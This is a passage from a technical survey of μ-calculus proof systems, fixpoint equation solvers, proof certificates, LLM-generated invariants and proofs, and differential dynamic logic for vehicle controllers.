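3. μX.(p ∨ ⟨−⟩X) → R follows by the rule.

Kozen could prove these axioms complete only for aconjunctive formulas, in which no least fixpoint stays active in both halves of a conjunction. The general case remained open for more than a decade. Walukiewicz (1995), in *A Complete Deductive System for the μ-Calculus*, first proved completeness for a different deductive system, with a stronger induction rule based on approximants. He published a proof for Kozen's own axioms in 2000. The two deductive systems therefore prove the same formulas, but the stronger rule cannot be derived from Kozen's. If the premises of Kozen's rule hold in every state of a given transition system, so does its conclusion. The stronger rule guarantees its conclusion only when its premises are valid, meaning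 that they hold in every transition system.

Tamura (2026), in *Tableau Consequence under Positive Contexts*, reconstructs the 2000 proof. In outline, it shows that if φ is unsatisfiable, meaning that it holds in no state of any system, then "not φ" is provable:

1. An unsatisfiable formula has a refutation, a tree of attempts to satisfy it in which every branch runs into a contradiction or unfolds a least fixpoint infinitely often.
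2. If the refutation never keeps the same least fixpoint active in both halves of a conjunction, Kozen's method turns it into a proof of "not φ".
3. Every formula φ has an equivalent normal form φ̂ that is aconjunctive. So if φ is unsatisfiable, "not φ̂" is provable.
4. The implication φ → φ̂ is also provable, and so "not φ" follows.

Step 4 is the difficult one, especially when φ is μX.α(X), because μX.α(X) need not be aconjunctive even if α is already in normal form. Walukiewicz lets φ̂ be the normal form of the whole formula, proves α(φ̂) → φ̂ by comparing the refutation trees of the two sides, and then applies Kozen's rule.

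The theorem also gives a completeness result for Dam and Gurov's sequents with ordinals. Dam and Gurov derive Kozen's axioms in their system, so the system can prove every valid sequent about unknown states if the sequent contains no ordinals or transition claims. This result does not cover sequents that contain programs.

Walukiewicz's proof depends on the cut rule, which makes it hard to automate because a program has to invent the lemmas. Afshari and Kloibhofer (2025) say it is still a major open problem whether Kozen's system remains complete without cut. Their paper, *Cut elimination for the alternation-free modal mu-calculus*, gives a procedure that removes cuts from cyclic proofs whose formulas have no alternation.

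### The incompleteness of Clo

In 2017 Bahareh Afshari and Graham Leigh claimed that Clo, a cyclic proof system without cut, was complete for the propositional μ-calculus. They used it to give a new proof that Kozen's axioms are complete. But Kloibhofer (2023), in *A note on the incompleteness of Afshari & Leigh's system Clo*, found a valid sequent that Clo cannot prove. It is ⊢ A, B, where

A = νX.⟨−⟩(¬p ∧ ([−]X ∨ ⟨−⟩νY.[−](p ∧ ([−]X ∨ ⟨−⟩Y))))

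B = νY.[−](p ∧ ([−]A ∨ ⟨−⟩Y))

A holds exactly where some next state lacks p, and B holds exactly where every next state has p, so one of them always holds. Both formulas contain the extra condition [−]A ∨ ⟨−⟩B, which is true everywhere because any next state that fails A satisfies B.

A proof attempt unfolds A and B, follows a transition, and arrives back at ⊢ A, B along several branches. On one branch both formulas descend from the old A, and on another both descend from the old B. The usual condition on traces accepts these loops because all the fixpoints involved are greatest fixpoints. Clo instead gives each unfolded fixpoint a name, passes the name on to its descendants, and closes a loop only if the sequent returns with suitable names. Suppose the proof unfolds A first and names it x, then unfolds B and names it y. The second loop must return to a sequent in which A's descendant carries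 x. On the branch where both formulas descend from B, neither carries x, so the loop cannot close. Unfolding B first causes the same problem on the branch where both formulas descend from A.

Walukiewicz's theorem does not depend on Clo, so Kozen's axioms are still complete. Afshari, Leigh and Menéndez Turata (2024), in *Demystifying μ*, accept the counterexample and repair much of the 2017 argument:

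- Clo with the cut rule added is complete, and it proves the same sequents as Kozen's axioms. This gives a new completeness proof, though one that still relies on normal forms.
- Without cut, the system is complete for sequents with a single formula on the right and, on the left, only formulas built from normal forms without any further use of μ.

Other cyclic systems, with more liberal rules for closing loops, are complete without cut. The error also affected game logic, a related logic for reasoning about two-player games, because a published completeness proof for its propositional version relied on Clo. In 2025 Abou El Wafa and Platzer described the completeness of propositional game logic as an open question again.

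### A complete calculus for recursive processes

Schöpp and Simpson's sequent calculus works for many process languages, and they prove it complete for one infinite-state class, the context-free processes. A state of such a process is a finite word, and each transition replaces only the first symbol with another word. The word is like the stack of unfinished calls in a program with recursive procedures.

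One example has a single symbol, P, with the transitions P –a→ PP and P –b→ ε, where ε is the empty word. Each a lengthens the word by one symbol, and each b shortens it by one. The formula νX.μY.([a]X ∧ [b]Y) means that every infinite path contains infinitely many a's. It holds because a word of length n allows at most n b's in a row.

The process has infinitely many states, no two of which are bisimilar. A run of a's passes through P, PP, PPP and so on without repeating a state, so a proof that only follows transitions never ends. The calculus avoids this by replacing the rest of the word with an unknown x and proving sequents of the form "if x has these properties, then Px satisfies φ". For a given process and formula, the proof needs only finitely many such sequents, so every branch eventually repeats one. Schöpp and Simpson show that whenever a context-free process satisfies a formula,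 the resulting loops give a proof.

The theorem does not conflict with the undecidability result. A single stack can store one unbounded counter, but a two-counter machine needs two.

### Relative completeness

Gödel's theorem limits every proof system that handles numbers, however good its rules for programs are. In the 1970s Stephen Cook assessed the program rules separately by asking what they can prove if all true statements about the data count as axioms. A system is relatively complete if it can then prove every true claim. Cook showed that Tony Hoare's calculus for programs is relatively complete, and David Harel extended the result to dynamic logic, which has a modality for each program.

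The safety claim for two-counter machines shows how such a proof works. A single number can encode a finite run, so an arithmetical formula I(i, x, y) can express that there is a run from (1, 0, 0) to (i, x, y). I holds at the start, and every transition preserves it. If the machine never halts, I is also false in every state with i = 0. These three facts are true statements of arithmetic, so the proof can use them as axioms. Together they make I an invariant that proves the claim.

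However, the third fact is just the original claim in another notation. Relative completeness guarantees that a suitable invariant exists, but the user still has to find one and prove the facts about it. In practice, users look for a simpler condition, such as b ≥ d for the robot with a battery. Its sequents involve only addition and comparison, and a program can decide all such statements.

Cook's method requires a data language that can express every claim about programs. First-order arithmetic cannot do this for the full first-order μ-calculus, because a least fixpoint over the natural numbers can define relations that no arithmetical formula defines, including truth for arithmetical formulas. Completeness then requires a stronger set of axioms. Abou El Wafa and Platzer show that their μ-calculus with differential equations is complete relative to first-order fixpoint logic, so the assumed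 facts may contain fixpoints.

Bradfield and Stirling's proof method for infinite sets of states is complete in a similar sense. Cleaveland and Keiren confirm that every true judgement S ⊢ φ has a successful finite proof, even though model checking for infinite-state systems is undecidable. The proof may use any set of states, and its last step may require showing that one set is contained in another or that an order is well-founded. No program can check all such conditions, so there may be no mechanical way to recognise a successful proof.

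### Systems with data that remain decidable

If a system meets certain restrictions, a program can decide every formula of the corresponding logic. In the table, b is a fixed number.

| Systems | Restriction | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic transition systems | finitely many classes of bisimilar states | propositional μ-calculus |
| Timed automata | finitely many locations and clocks; all clocks run at the same rate; transitions only compare clocks with whole numbers and reset them to 0 | propositional μ-calculus |
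| Databases with deterministic services | at most b different values along any one run | μLa |
| Databases with nondeterministic services | at most b different values in any one state | μLp |
| Generic systems | at most b objects in any one state | μL |

*A Classification of Symbolic Transition Systems* covers the first row. In this case, computing a fixpoint stage by stage always terminates because each stage is a union of bisimilarity classes, of which there are finitely many. The program must also be able to represent these sets and compute their predecessors. Timed automata fit this pattern if one ignores the exact lengths of delays.

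In the database rows, an outside service such as a user or a web form supplies new values. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues call a service deterministic if it always gives the same answer to the same request. If answers can change, limiting the number of distinct values in a whole run would be too strict, since it would also limit how often the system can ask for new data. They therefore limit only the number of values stored at one time, so a run may still go through infinitely many. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* gives a similar result for the situation calculus and a way to check whether a system respects a given bound.

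The last row is the 2018 theorem of Calvanese and colleagues, which allows unrestricted quantifiers. The finite model depends on the formula, because a single finite model may not work for every formula. For every n, a μL formula can express that n different people can each become a student. A system with an unlimited supply of people may satisfy all these formulas, but a finite model with k people fails the one for n = k + 1.

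If the formula has k data variables, the check has to distinguish at most b objects in the current state, b in the next state and k held by the variables at any transition. Because the system is generic, all other objects are interchangeable, except those named in its description. A pool of 2b + k objects, plus the named ones, is therefore enough, and the check can reuse an object once nothing refers to it. With a finite pool and a fixed list of database tables, there are finitely many states, but a program must still be able to compute the transitions between them.

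Neither restriction in the last row is enough alone. A two-counter machine stores only three numbers in each state, but it is not generic, because it calculates with them. The machine can instead represent each counter by the number of rows in a table, adding a row with a new name to count up and deleting a row to count down. This version is generic, but its tables have no size limit. The theorem does not cover the robot with a battery either, because the robot calculates with its numbers.

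### What a failed proof search means

| Result of the search | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| A run that reaches a bad state | The safety claim is false for the system as described |
| A complete search of a finite system finds no proof | The claim is false, if the proof system is complete for finite systems |
| One step of an attempted proof fails | The chosen invariant, lemma or ranking function does not work, but the claim may still be true |
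| The search runs out of time or memory | The claim may be true or false |

A failed proof step can still be useful because it identifies a state to check. With "not stranded" as the invariant, the robot's safety proof failed at state (2, 1), so the engineer next needs to find out whether the robot can reach that state. If it can, the engineer has found a real fault; otherwise, the invariant must exclude the state, as b ≥ d does.

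It therefore makes sense to search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. If a program can list all transitions from each state, a systematic search will eventually refute any false safety claim, but it may not refute a false liveness claim. For example, a machine that keeps adding 1 to x never halts, but it never repeats a state either, so a search for a loop finds nothing. Refuting the claim that it eventually halts requires a proof that it can run forever, which may need its own invariant. If neither search has finished after a week, the engineer knows only that the runs examined so far contain no counterexample.

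## Automatic solvers and checkable certificates

Many solvers first combine the system and the formula into a single set of fixpoint equations. This requires a description of the system as a list of rules, each with a condition, an action and an effect on the data, like the table that introduced the robot. Each fixpoint in the formula gets its own equation, whose variable takes the system's data as arguments. A box [a]φ becomes "for every value that a can carry, if a is possible, then φ holds of the new data". A diamond ⟨a⟩φ becomes "for at least one value that a can carry, a is possible and φ holds of the new data".

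For "the robot is never stranded", the result is

νX(d, b) = (d = 0 ∨ b ≥ 1) ∧ (b ≥ d + 2 → X(d + 1, b − 1)) ∧ ((d ≥ 1 ∧ b ≥ 1) → X(d − 1, b − 1)) ∧ ∀n ≥ 1.(d = 0 → X(0, n))

The first condition is that the robot is not stranded now, and the others cover "out", "home" and charge(n). The robot is safe exactly when X(0, 0) is true in the greatest solution.

"The robot can always get back to the dock" has two fixpoints and needs two equations. The first is the equation above with Y(d, b) in place of "d = 0 ∨ b ≥ 1". The second is

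μY(d, b) = d = 0 ∨ (b ≥ d + 2 ∧ Y(d + 1, b − 1)) ∨ (d ≥ 1 ∧ b ≥ 1 ∧ Y(d − 1, b − 1))

Charging needs no clause here because it is possible only when d = 0. The equation for the outer fixpoint comes first, and the order can change the solution. For example, both variables are true when νX = Y is followed by μY = X, but both are false if the equations are swapped.

Researchers call such a list a parameterised Boolean equation system, or PBES. *Generating and Solving Symbolic Parity Games* (2014) defines PBESs alongside a first-order modal μ-calculus whose fixpoints carry data. If a formula has its own data, such as the counter m of the robot's moves since its last charge, the equation takes that data as an extra argument, as in Z(d, b, m). The mCRL2 toolset, which analyses communicating systems, uses PBESs to check whether a process satisfies a formula. According to *A Comprehensive History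 of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), the toolset's developers chose the μ-calculus as the language for stating properties because it is so expressive.

### Expansion and symbolic exploration

The most direct way to solve the equations is to replace the arguments by values, starting from the variable in question. If the robot's charge is at most 3, six variables are enough:

| Variable | Variables that must also be true |
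| --- | --- |
| X(0, 0) | X(0, 1), X(0, 2), X(0, 3) |
| X(0, 1) | X(0, 1), X(0, 2), X(0, 3) |
| X(0, 2) | X(0, 1), X(0, 2), X(0, 3), X(1, 1) |
| X(0, 3) | X(0, 1), X(0, 2), X(0, 3), X(1, 2) |
| X(1, 1) | X(0, 0) |
| X(1, 2) | X(0, 1) |

None of these states is stranded, so all six variables are true in the greatest solution. In general, the expanded equations are equivalent to a parity game, which mCRL2 solves with a recursive algorithm. Without the cap, X(0, 0) depends on X(0, n) for every n, so the expansion never ends.

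Simplifying the equations before solving them can save a lot of work, and it only has to preserve the truth of the initial variable. To find X(0) from νX(n) = n > 4 ∨ X(n + 1), a program visits X(0) through X(5). Substituting the equation into itself gives νX(n) = n > 3 ∨ X(n + 2), so the program only has to visit X(0), X(2) and X(4). But substituting everywhere can make the equations much larger. In *Selective Chaining of Parameterised Boolean Equation Systems*, Booy and Willemse (2026) therefore substitute only where simple tests suggest a gain.

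This substitution method was tested on control software for a Dutch lock complex, a storm surge barrier and a pneumatic cylinder. At best, it cut time 25-fold and memory 14-fold. Checking one property of the lock complex took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 29 hours. The gain for the pneumatic cylinder was only about 10%. The method barely helped on models with many parallel components, because each of their equations depends on many different successors, so few substitutions are worth making.

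Symbolic exploration stores whole sets of variables in decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that share common parts. The developers of mCRL2 call this their most successful approach and report solving real systems with well over 10^50 variables, while they put the limit for listing states one by one at around 10^10. The method still requires each argument to have finitely many possible values, or some other way to keep the exploration finite.

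For unbounded data, mCRL2 can group variables into classes. Two classes, b ≥ d and b < d, would be enough for the robot, because the equation for a state in the first class refers only to other states in that class. But these classes are hard to find. A program that starts with "stranded" and "not stranded" and keeps splitting classes would never finish, just like the stage-by-stage computation of the fixpoint. An early tool for mCRL2's predecessor proved properties of infinite state spaces by computing fixpoints symbolically, but it performed poorly on larger industrial systems and alternating fixpoints.

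### Searching for an invariant and a ranking together

Constraint solvers look for the invariant directly. To show that X(0, 0) is true, it is enough to find a condition I that holds at (0, 0) and implies the right-hand side of the equation with I in place of X. A solver may try conditions of the form p·d + q·b + r ≥ 0 and look for suitable numbers p, q and r. For the robot, p = −1, q = 1 and r = 0 give b ≥ d.

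A least fixpoint also needs a ranking. Kura and Unno (2026), in *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics via a Least-to-Greatest Transformation*, explain the usual method with a loop that subtracts 1 from x until x = 0. The integers from which it stops are the solution of

μX(x) = x = 0 ∨ X(x − 1)

The method replaces this equation by

νX(x) = x = 0 ∨ (X(x − 1) ∧ R(x, x − 1))

where R may be any well-founded relation. Since R rules out infinite descent, every x in the new solution is also in the old one. To prove that the loop stops from 100, the solver has to find R and a condition I that satisfy two constraints:

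- I(100)
- I(x) → (x = 0 ∨ (I(x − 1) ∧ R(x, x − 1)))

The solver can take I(x) to be x ≥ 0 and R(x, y) to be x > y ≥ 0. For the claim that the robot eventually docks, the corresponding solution is the invariant b ≥ d and a relation that requires the battery level to fall. The solver finds the invariant and the relation at the same time, whereas Bradfield and Stirling's proof method relied on a person to supply them.

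*Modular Primal-Dual Fixpoint Logic Solving for Temporal Verification* (Unno, Terauchi and colleagues, 2023) presents MuVal, a solver that runs this search for a formula and its negation in parallel. The two searches exchange partial results. For example, if one shows that a robot at (1, 0) never docks, the other can discard every candidate invariant that includes (1, 0). MuVal solved more termination problems than AProVE, which won the 2021 Termination Competition.

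Two later solvers vary the method. MuStrat, from *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025), was often faster than MuVal on proofs that depend on finding a good strategy, such as proofs that a program can run forever. MuVal's equations carry copies of the arguments from earlier visits to a fixpoint, so that the solver can compare them with the current ones. Kura and Unno's MuValPPM handles nested fixpoints without these copies, but often has to find more ranking functions.

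Kura and Unno compared all three with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. One set of problems covers temporal properties, including some in the full modal μ-calculus, and the other covers termination of programs over integers.

| Solver | Temporal problems solved (of 202) | Termination problems solved (of 1,222) | Termination problems that only this solver solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuVal | 192 | 1,016 | 14 |
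| MuValPPM | 189 | 986 | 6 |
| MuStrat | 175 | 811 | 39 |

MuStrat solved the fewest problems overall, but it had the largest number of problems that only one solver could solve. Running all three solvers in parallel would have solved 1,066 of the termination problems.

### Games with unbounded data

Related solvers handle games over unbounded data, where a controller must reach its goal whatever inputs it receives. The states from which it can do so form a least fixpoint, and computing that fixpoint stage by stage may never end.

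*Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives an example in which a controller has to bring a number y down to 0. It can lower y only if x ≤ 0 or the environment permits it, and otherwise it can lower x. Each time y falls, the environment gives x a new value, which may be arbitrarily large. The controller still wins, because every step either lowers y or leaves y unchanged and lowers x. Once a solver has found this argument, it can add infinitely many states to the fixpoint in one step, which Heim and Dimitrova call acceleration. Earlier tools failed on the example because they had to find the whole argument at once. The new method builds it from two simpler arguments, one for x and one for y.

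The new method solved 195 of 239 published problems within 20 minutes each. Issy, the tool it extends, solved 191, or 113 with acceleration switched off. MuVal solved 84. Syntheos and sweap could handle only some of the problems; Syntheos solved 47 of 180, and sweap solved 20 of 206. These comparisons are rough because each tool has its own input format, and automatic translation made some problems more complicated, especially for sweap, which cannot directly express inputs with unboundedly many values.

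### Invariants and proofs from language models

The solvers above search for conditions of a fixed shape, but a language model can generate conditions of any shape for a verifier to check. If the check fails at some state, as it does at (2, 1) for "not stranded", the model can use that state to generate another condition. Bad conditions waste time, but they cannot lead to a false proof as long as the verifier is sound.

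Language models can now find loop invariants, the conditions that hold on every pass through a loop, well for small programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reviews several experiments. GPT-3.5 found correct invariants for 50.5% of 106 C programs when given 15 attempts and a basic prompt, and for 84.9% when it also received typical patterns, earlier candidates and the verifier's feedback. A later system reached 97.8% on 316 C programs, and another, which combined reasoning models with constraint solvers, solved every problem in the Code2Inv benchmark.

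DafnyBench removes invariants and other hints from verified programs in the language Dafny, and a model has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program again. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% with newer models. About 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model.

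Success rates depend heavily on the type of code. *ConVer* (2026) uses models to generate loop invariants and contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees. Depending on the model, it verified 82% to 96% of 45 standard examples, but only a third to a half of six pointer-heavy programs that parse security certificates. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models each annotated 303 functions for the verifier VeriFast, once from each of three kinds of input. Only 31.4% of the 2,727 results passed, and the rate was near 12% for functions with loops and for concurrent programs. More complete input specifications raised the pass rate.

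Language models have also written whole proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) has 849 proof tasks from nine systems written in the programming language Rust. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of them, while the weakest model tested, o4-mini, completed 17%, or 41% with a more guided procedure. On 460 tasks without ready-made lemmas, Opus 4.5 still completed 87%, but the average cost rose from about $14 to $52 per task. Models also finished some proofs that human experts had not yet completed.

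These percentages measure different things. DafnyBench fixes the specification in advance, so a success means the program does what someone wanted. If the model also writes the specification, the verifier may accept a claim that is true but useless, such as that a function returns some number. A success can also depend on how the verifier models the data. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), which tests models of up to 120 billion parameters on 520 problems, gives a separate count of the properties that hold only if integers can grow without limit. On real hardware, an integer has a fixed width, so adding 1 to the largest value can produce a negative number.

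### Why a "yes" needs evidence

If a solver reports that the robot can become stranded, it can print a run in which this happens, and an engineer can replay that run to check the result. A report that the robot is never stranded covers infinitely many runs, so there is no single run to replay, and a bug in the solver could go unnoticed.

Such bugs are hard to find by testing. mCRL2 stores its data in a library of shared terms, and its developers' first attempt at a parallel version had a bug that could completely mix up a shared list, but only under very specific circumstances. Proving the next set of algorithms correct with the theorem prover PVS took several years, and the resulting programs were generally slower than ordinary single-processor ones.

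A cheaper option is to leave the solver unverified and make it output a certificate that a small program can check. For equation systems, the certificate can be a proof graph, whose nodes are variables such as X(0, 0). Stramaglia, Keiren and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evidence Generation for Modal μ-Calculus Model Checking (extended version)*, give two conditions for a valid one:

- If all the variables that a node points to are true, the right-hand side of the node's own equation is true.
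- On every infinite path, the outermost fixpoint that recurs for ever is a greatest fixpoint.

The table for the capped robot is a proof graph if we draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it depends on. The only fixpoint is ν, so the second condition holds automatically. Without the cap, the proof graph consists of every X(d, b) with b ≥ d. This graph is infinite, so a checker cannot go through it node by node, but it can check the formula b ≥ d with the same five lines of arithmetic.

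A proof graph of this kind does not record which actions the system took, and engineers need to know them. An older method adds two new variables for each transition from s to s′: Z⁺(s, s′), which is always true, and Z⁻(s, s′), which is always false. For a diamond, it replaces X(s′) by

(X(s′) ∨ Z⁻(s, s′)) ∧ Z⁺(s, s′)

The solution stays the same, but a proof that uses the transition must now include Z⁺(s, s′). The drawback is the number of extra variables, which in one small example increased the total from 2,000 to about a million.

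Stramaglia and colleagues first solve the equations without the extra variables. They then add them only for the transitions that the first solution needs, which left five variables in the small example. In a model of a mechanical lung ventilator, the first step covered about 6 × 10^23 variables, while the final evidence for one property had 5,950. The whole computation took 30 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for the answer without evidence. The older method did not finish within the one-hour limit. When the evidence covers most of the state space, the two-step method can be slower because it explores nearly all of that space twice.

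### Winning strategies as certificates

Hofmann and Rueß (2013), in *Certification for μ calculus with winning strategies*, certify that a formula is true by giving a winning strategy for Eve in the parity game. The strategy specifies one move for each of her positions. To check it, a program deletes her other moves and looks for a reachable cycle whose highest rank is odd. The strategy is valid if and only if no such cycle exists.

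There may be too many cycles to list, so the program works with strongly connected components. These are the largest groups of positions in which each can be reached from every other. The check goes as follows:

1. Split the reachable part of the game into components, and ignore single positions that have no move back to themselves.
2. If the highest rank in some component is odd, reject the strategy.
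3. If it is even, delete the positions with that rank and split what is left of the component again.
4. Accept the strategy when no cycles remain.

Hofmann and Rueß summarise the test as requiring that no reachable component has an odd highest rank, but the test also needs step 3. An example is the machine that can keep waiting, go to work, or return from work to waiting, with p true only at work. The formula νX.μY.((p ∧ [−]X) ∨ [−]Y) means that every path meets p infinitely often, which is false because the machine can wait for ever. If Eve's strategy is to choose the left half of the formula at work and the right half while waiting, the game has a component that contains unfoldings of both X, with rank 2, and Y, with rank 1. The highest rank in this component is even, so a program that stopped there would accept the false claim. Deleting the positions of rank 2 leaves the waiting loop,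 whose highest rank is 1, so the strategy fails.

The certificate has to contain Eve's moves, not just the positions from which she can win, because she could stay in those positions forever without reaching p.

Hofmann and Rueß compute the strategy during the usual stage-by-stage fixpoint evaluation. For a system with |S| states and a formula of length |φ|, this takes memory at most proportional to |S|² · |φ|². Proof trees like those that Stirling and Walker's method builds can grow exponentially with the number of states. For the capped robot's safety formula, Adam makes all the choices, so the certificate is empty and the checker has to explore the reachable game itself. The certificate therefore saves little computation here, but one no longer has to trust the solver.

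The checker itself must still be trusted, so Hofmann and Rueß propose writing it as a program inside PVS and proving it correct there, following an approach that Shankar calls the "kernel of truth". Only the short procedure above needs a proof, so the model checker can change without a new one. They suggest using the certificates in safety arguments for critical systems. Some AI safety proposals rely on the same division of labour.

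Even a verified checker confirms only that a certificate is valid for the problem it receives, which may misrepresent the original system. Heim and Dimitrova discarded hand-translated benchmarks from earlier work after finding serious mistakes in some of them, including assumptions that could never be true. Any conclusion follows from such an assumption, so a solver could produce a valid certificate whether or not the original system was safe. A checker can guard against translation errors by building the game from the system's rules and the formula, but then someone has to prove that translation correct too.

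## Continuous motion and adversarial environments

The robot in the earlier examples jumps from one whole-numbered distance to the next. A real vehicle passes through every position in between, and it needs room to brake. Its surroundings also change, for example when another car pulls in ahead. If a model leaves these things out, a correct proof about the model may not apply to the vehicle.

In a hybrid system, a computer makes decisions at separate moments while physical quantities change continuously. André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for such systems, and KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are theorem provers for this logic. According to *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), researchers have used KeYmaera to verify lane controllers for motorway traffic, collision avoidance manoeuvres for aircraft and cooperation protocols of the European Train Control System.

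### Differential equations as transitions

A differential equation states how fast a quantity changes. In this section x′ means the rate of change of x, not its next value. A vehicle with position x, speed v and acceleration a obeys

x′ = v, v′ = a

If a is constant, then after t seconds the speed is v + at and the position is x + vt + at²/2.

We turn the equations into transitions by drawing an arrow from each state to every state that the solution passes through. Suppose a vehicle at x = 0 has a speed of 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Arrows lead from this state to position 17.5 at speed 15 (after one second), to position 30 at speed 10 (after two), to position 40 at speed 0 (after four), and to all the states in between. The box formula □φ still holds if φ is true at every moment of the motion, and the diamond formula ◇φ if φ is true at some moment.

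Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, show how to limit the motion with a condition after the sign &:

{x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

Here t is a clock. The motion must end before the speed becomes negative, and at the latest when the clock reaches ε. We can combine such motions with assignments like a := −5 and with four other constructs:

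- ?φ continues only if φ is true, and otherwise discards the run.
- α; β runs α and then β.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β.
- α* repeats α any finite number of times.

The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α. For the loop α*, [α*]φ is the greatest fixpoint νX.(φ ∧ [α]X), which is the "always" formula with a complete run of α as each transition.

### Stopping before a point

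Suppose a vehicle brakes with deceleration A and must not pass the point m. The condition x ≤ m is not an invariant, because a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second one metre before m will pass m whatever it does.

To find a stronger condition, we work out where the vehicle stops. Braking from speed v takes v/A seconds. In that time the vehicle travels

v · (v/A) − A(v/A)²/2 = v²/2A

It therefore stops at x + v²/2A. This is at most m exactly when

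v² ≤ 2A(m − x)

The condition implies x ≤ m, since v² is never negative. Braking preserves the condition because, when v′ = −A, the stopping point x + v²/2A changes at the rate v + v · v′/A = v − v = 0. This check uses only the rates of change, so the same method can work for equations whose solutions have no simple formula.

With A = 5 and v = 20, the vehicle needs 400/10 = 40 metres.

### Acting only every ε seconds

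A controller reads its sensors and makes decisions at intervals. If the vehicle is exactly 40 metres from m and the controller chooses to accelerate, its next chance to brake comes too late.

Let C be the acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. In ε seconds of acceleration the vehicle travels vε + Cε²/2 and reaches speed v + Cε. It must still be able to stop from there, so the controller may accelerate only if

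m − x ≥ vε + Cε²/2 + (v + Cε)²/2A

It is enough to check the end of the interval, because the stopping point only moves forwards while the vehicle accelerates. One round of the controller is then

((?(m − x ≥ vε + Cε²/2 + (v + Cε)²/2A); a := C) ∪ a := −A); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The invariant of the loop is still v² ≤ 2A(m − x). The stricter condition applies only to acceleration, and braking is always allowed.

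Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, add a disturbance d to the acceleration, which may take any value between two limits in each round. The proof has to cover every value, however unlikely, because even a rare one may occur on a long drive. If d can be as high as 1, braking is only sure to slow the vehicle at A − 1. For a vehicle at 20 metres per second with A = 5, C = 2 and ε = 0.5, the distances are:

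| What happens | Distance needed to stop |
| --- | --- |
| brake at once | 40 m |
| keep the same speed for 0.5 s, then brake | 50 m |
| accelerate for 0.5 s, then brake | 54.35 m |
| accelerate for 0.5 s, then brake, with d up to 1 | about 68.2 m |

The limit t ≤ ε is an assumption about the computer. If the controller misses a deadline, the proof no longer applies.

### An assumption that hides a fault

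The point m moves in traffic, so *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) lets the environment choose a new m in every round. A test discards any choice that leaves the vehicle unable to stop in time, because no controller could be safe in that case.

This test can make a bad controller look safe. Suppose a controller accelerates whenever it will not reach m before its next decision. At x = 0 and v = 20, with m = 50, it accelerates, although it should do so only if m is at least 54.35 metres away. Half a second later it is at 10.25 with a speed of 21, so it needs 44.1 metres to stop and has 39.75. But x ≤ m still holds, and the next round discards every run in which m stays at 50. A proof with the invariant x ≤ m can succeed because the obstacle moves out of the way in every run that remains.

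*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) examines this kind of error and uses KeYmaera X to confirm that models can be vulnerable to it. The remedy is to require v² ≤ 2A(m − x) as the invariant. The controller must then restore this condition at the end of each round, before the environment's test can discard the run.

### Games between a controller and its environment

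The box treats all choices alike, so it can check a given controller against every environment. To ask whether any safe controller exists, we need to separate the controller's choices from the environment's. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) does this with two players, Angel and Demon. The formula ⟨α⟩φ now means that Angel has a strategy in the game α that ensures φ, and [α]φ means that Demon has one. Angel makes the choices in α ∪ β, decides how long a motion lasts, and decides after each round of α* whether to continue. Demon makes the choice in α ∩ β, and αᵈ swaps the players' roles throughout α.

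Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, give a small example:

[(v := 1 ∩ v := −1); {x′ = v}] x ≠ 0

Demon picks a direction, and then Angel picks how long to move. If x is positive, Demon chooses v = 1 and x stays positive. If x is negative, Demon chooses v = −1. If x is 0, Angel wins by moving for zero seconds. The formula therefore holds exactly where x ≠ 0.

They use such games to derive the conditions for a train that must stay short of a point. Demon plays the controller and chooses between accelerating and braking, while Angel decides how long each motion lasts, up to the time limit, and when the loop ends. The states from which Demon can win form the largest possible invariant. Computing them directly would mean unfolding the loop endlessly, so the CESAR algorithm first makes the game harder for Demon by allowing only braking. Repeated braking is the same as one long period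 of braking, so the loop can be removed, and the remaining game gives the braking condition above (with > in place of ≥, because the train may not touch the point). This restriction doesn't exclude any state from which Demon could win, because if braking can't keep the train short of the point, no other strategy can. Acceleration is allowed exactly when it preserves the braking condition for one round, which gives the stricter condition. When a controller must switch between actions, the algorithm considers strategies with a limited number of switches.

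Platzer proved that one of the players always has a winning strategy. Computing where a player wins can take transfinitely many stages, like some of the fixpoints above. In these games a player chooses only how long a motion lasts, but *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) also lets players steer during the motion.

### Why data makes games and fixpoints equal

Rohit Parikh's game logic has the same operators, but its basic moves are abstract actions with no data. This propositional logic is strictly less expressive than the propositional μ-calculus, because each of its formulas translates into a μ-calculus formula with only two fixpoint variables, and some μ-calculus properties need more. *Complete Game Logic with Sabotage* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2024) makes game logic as expressive as the μ-calculus by adding a move that lets a player claim an action. An opponent who later tries to use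 that action loses.

With data, this extra move is unnecessary. Abou El Wafa and Platzer proved in 2022 that first-order game logic and the first-order μ-calculus can express the same properties, and their 2025 paper derives this from the result about sabotage. The difficulty in the translation is that a player may leave a game loop after any round, while a fixpoint formula returns to its start exactly when it reaches X. An ordinary variable can enforce this. For example,

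μX.(x = 0 ∨ ⟨x := x − 1⟩X)

becomes

⟨z := 1; (?z = 1; z := 0; (?x = 0 ∪ (x := x − 1; z := 1)))*; ?z = 0⟩true

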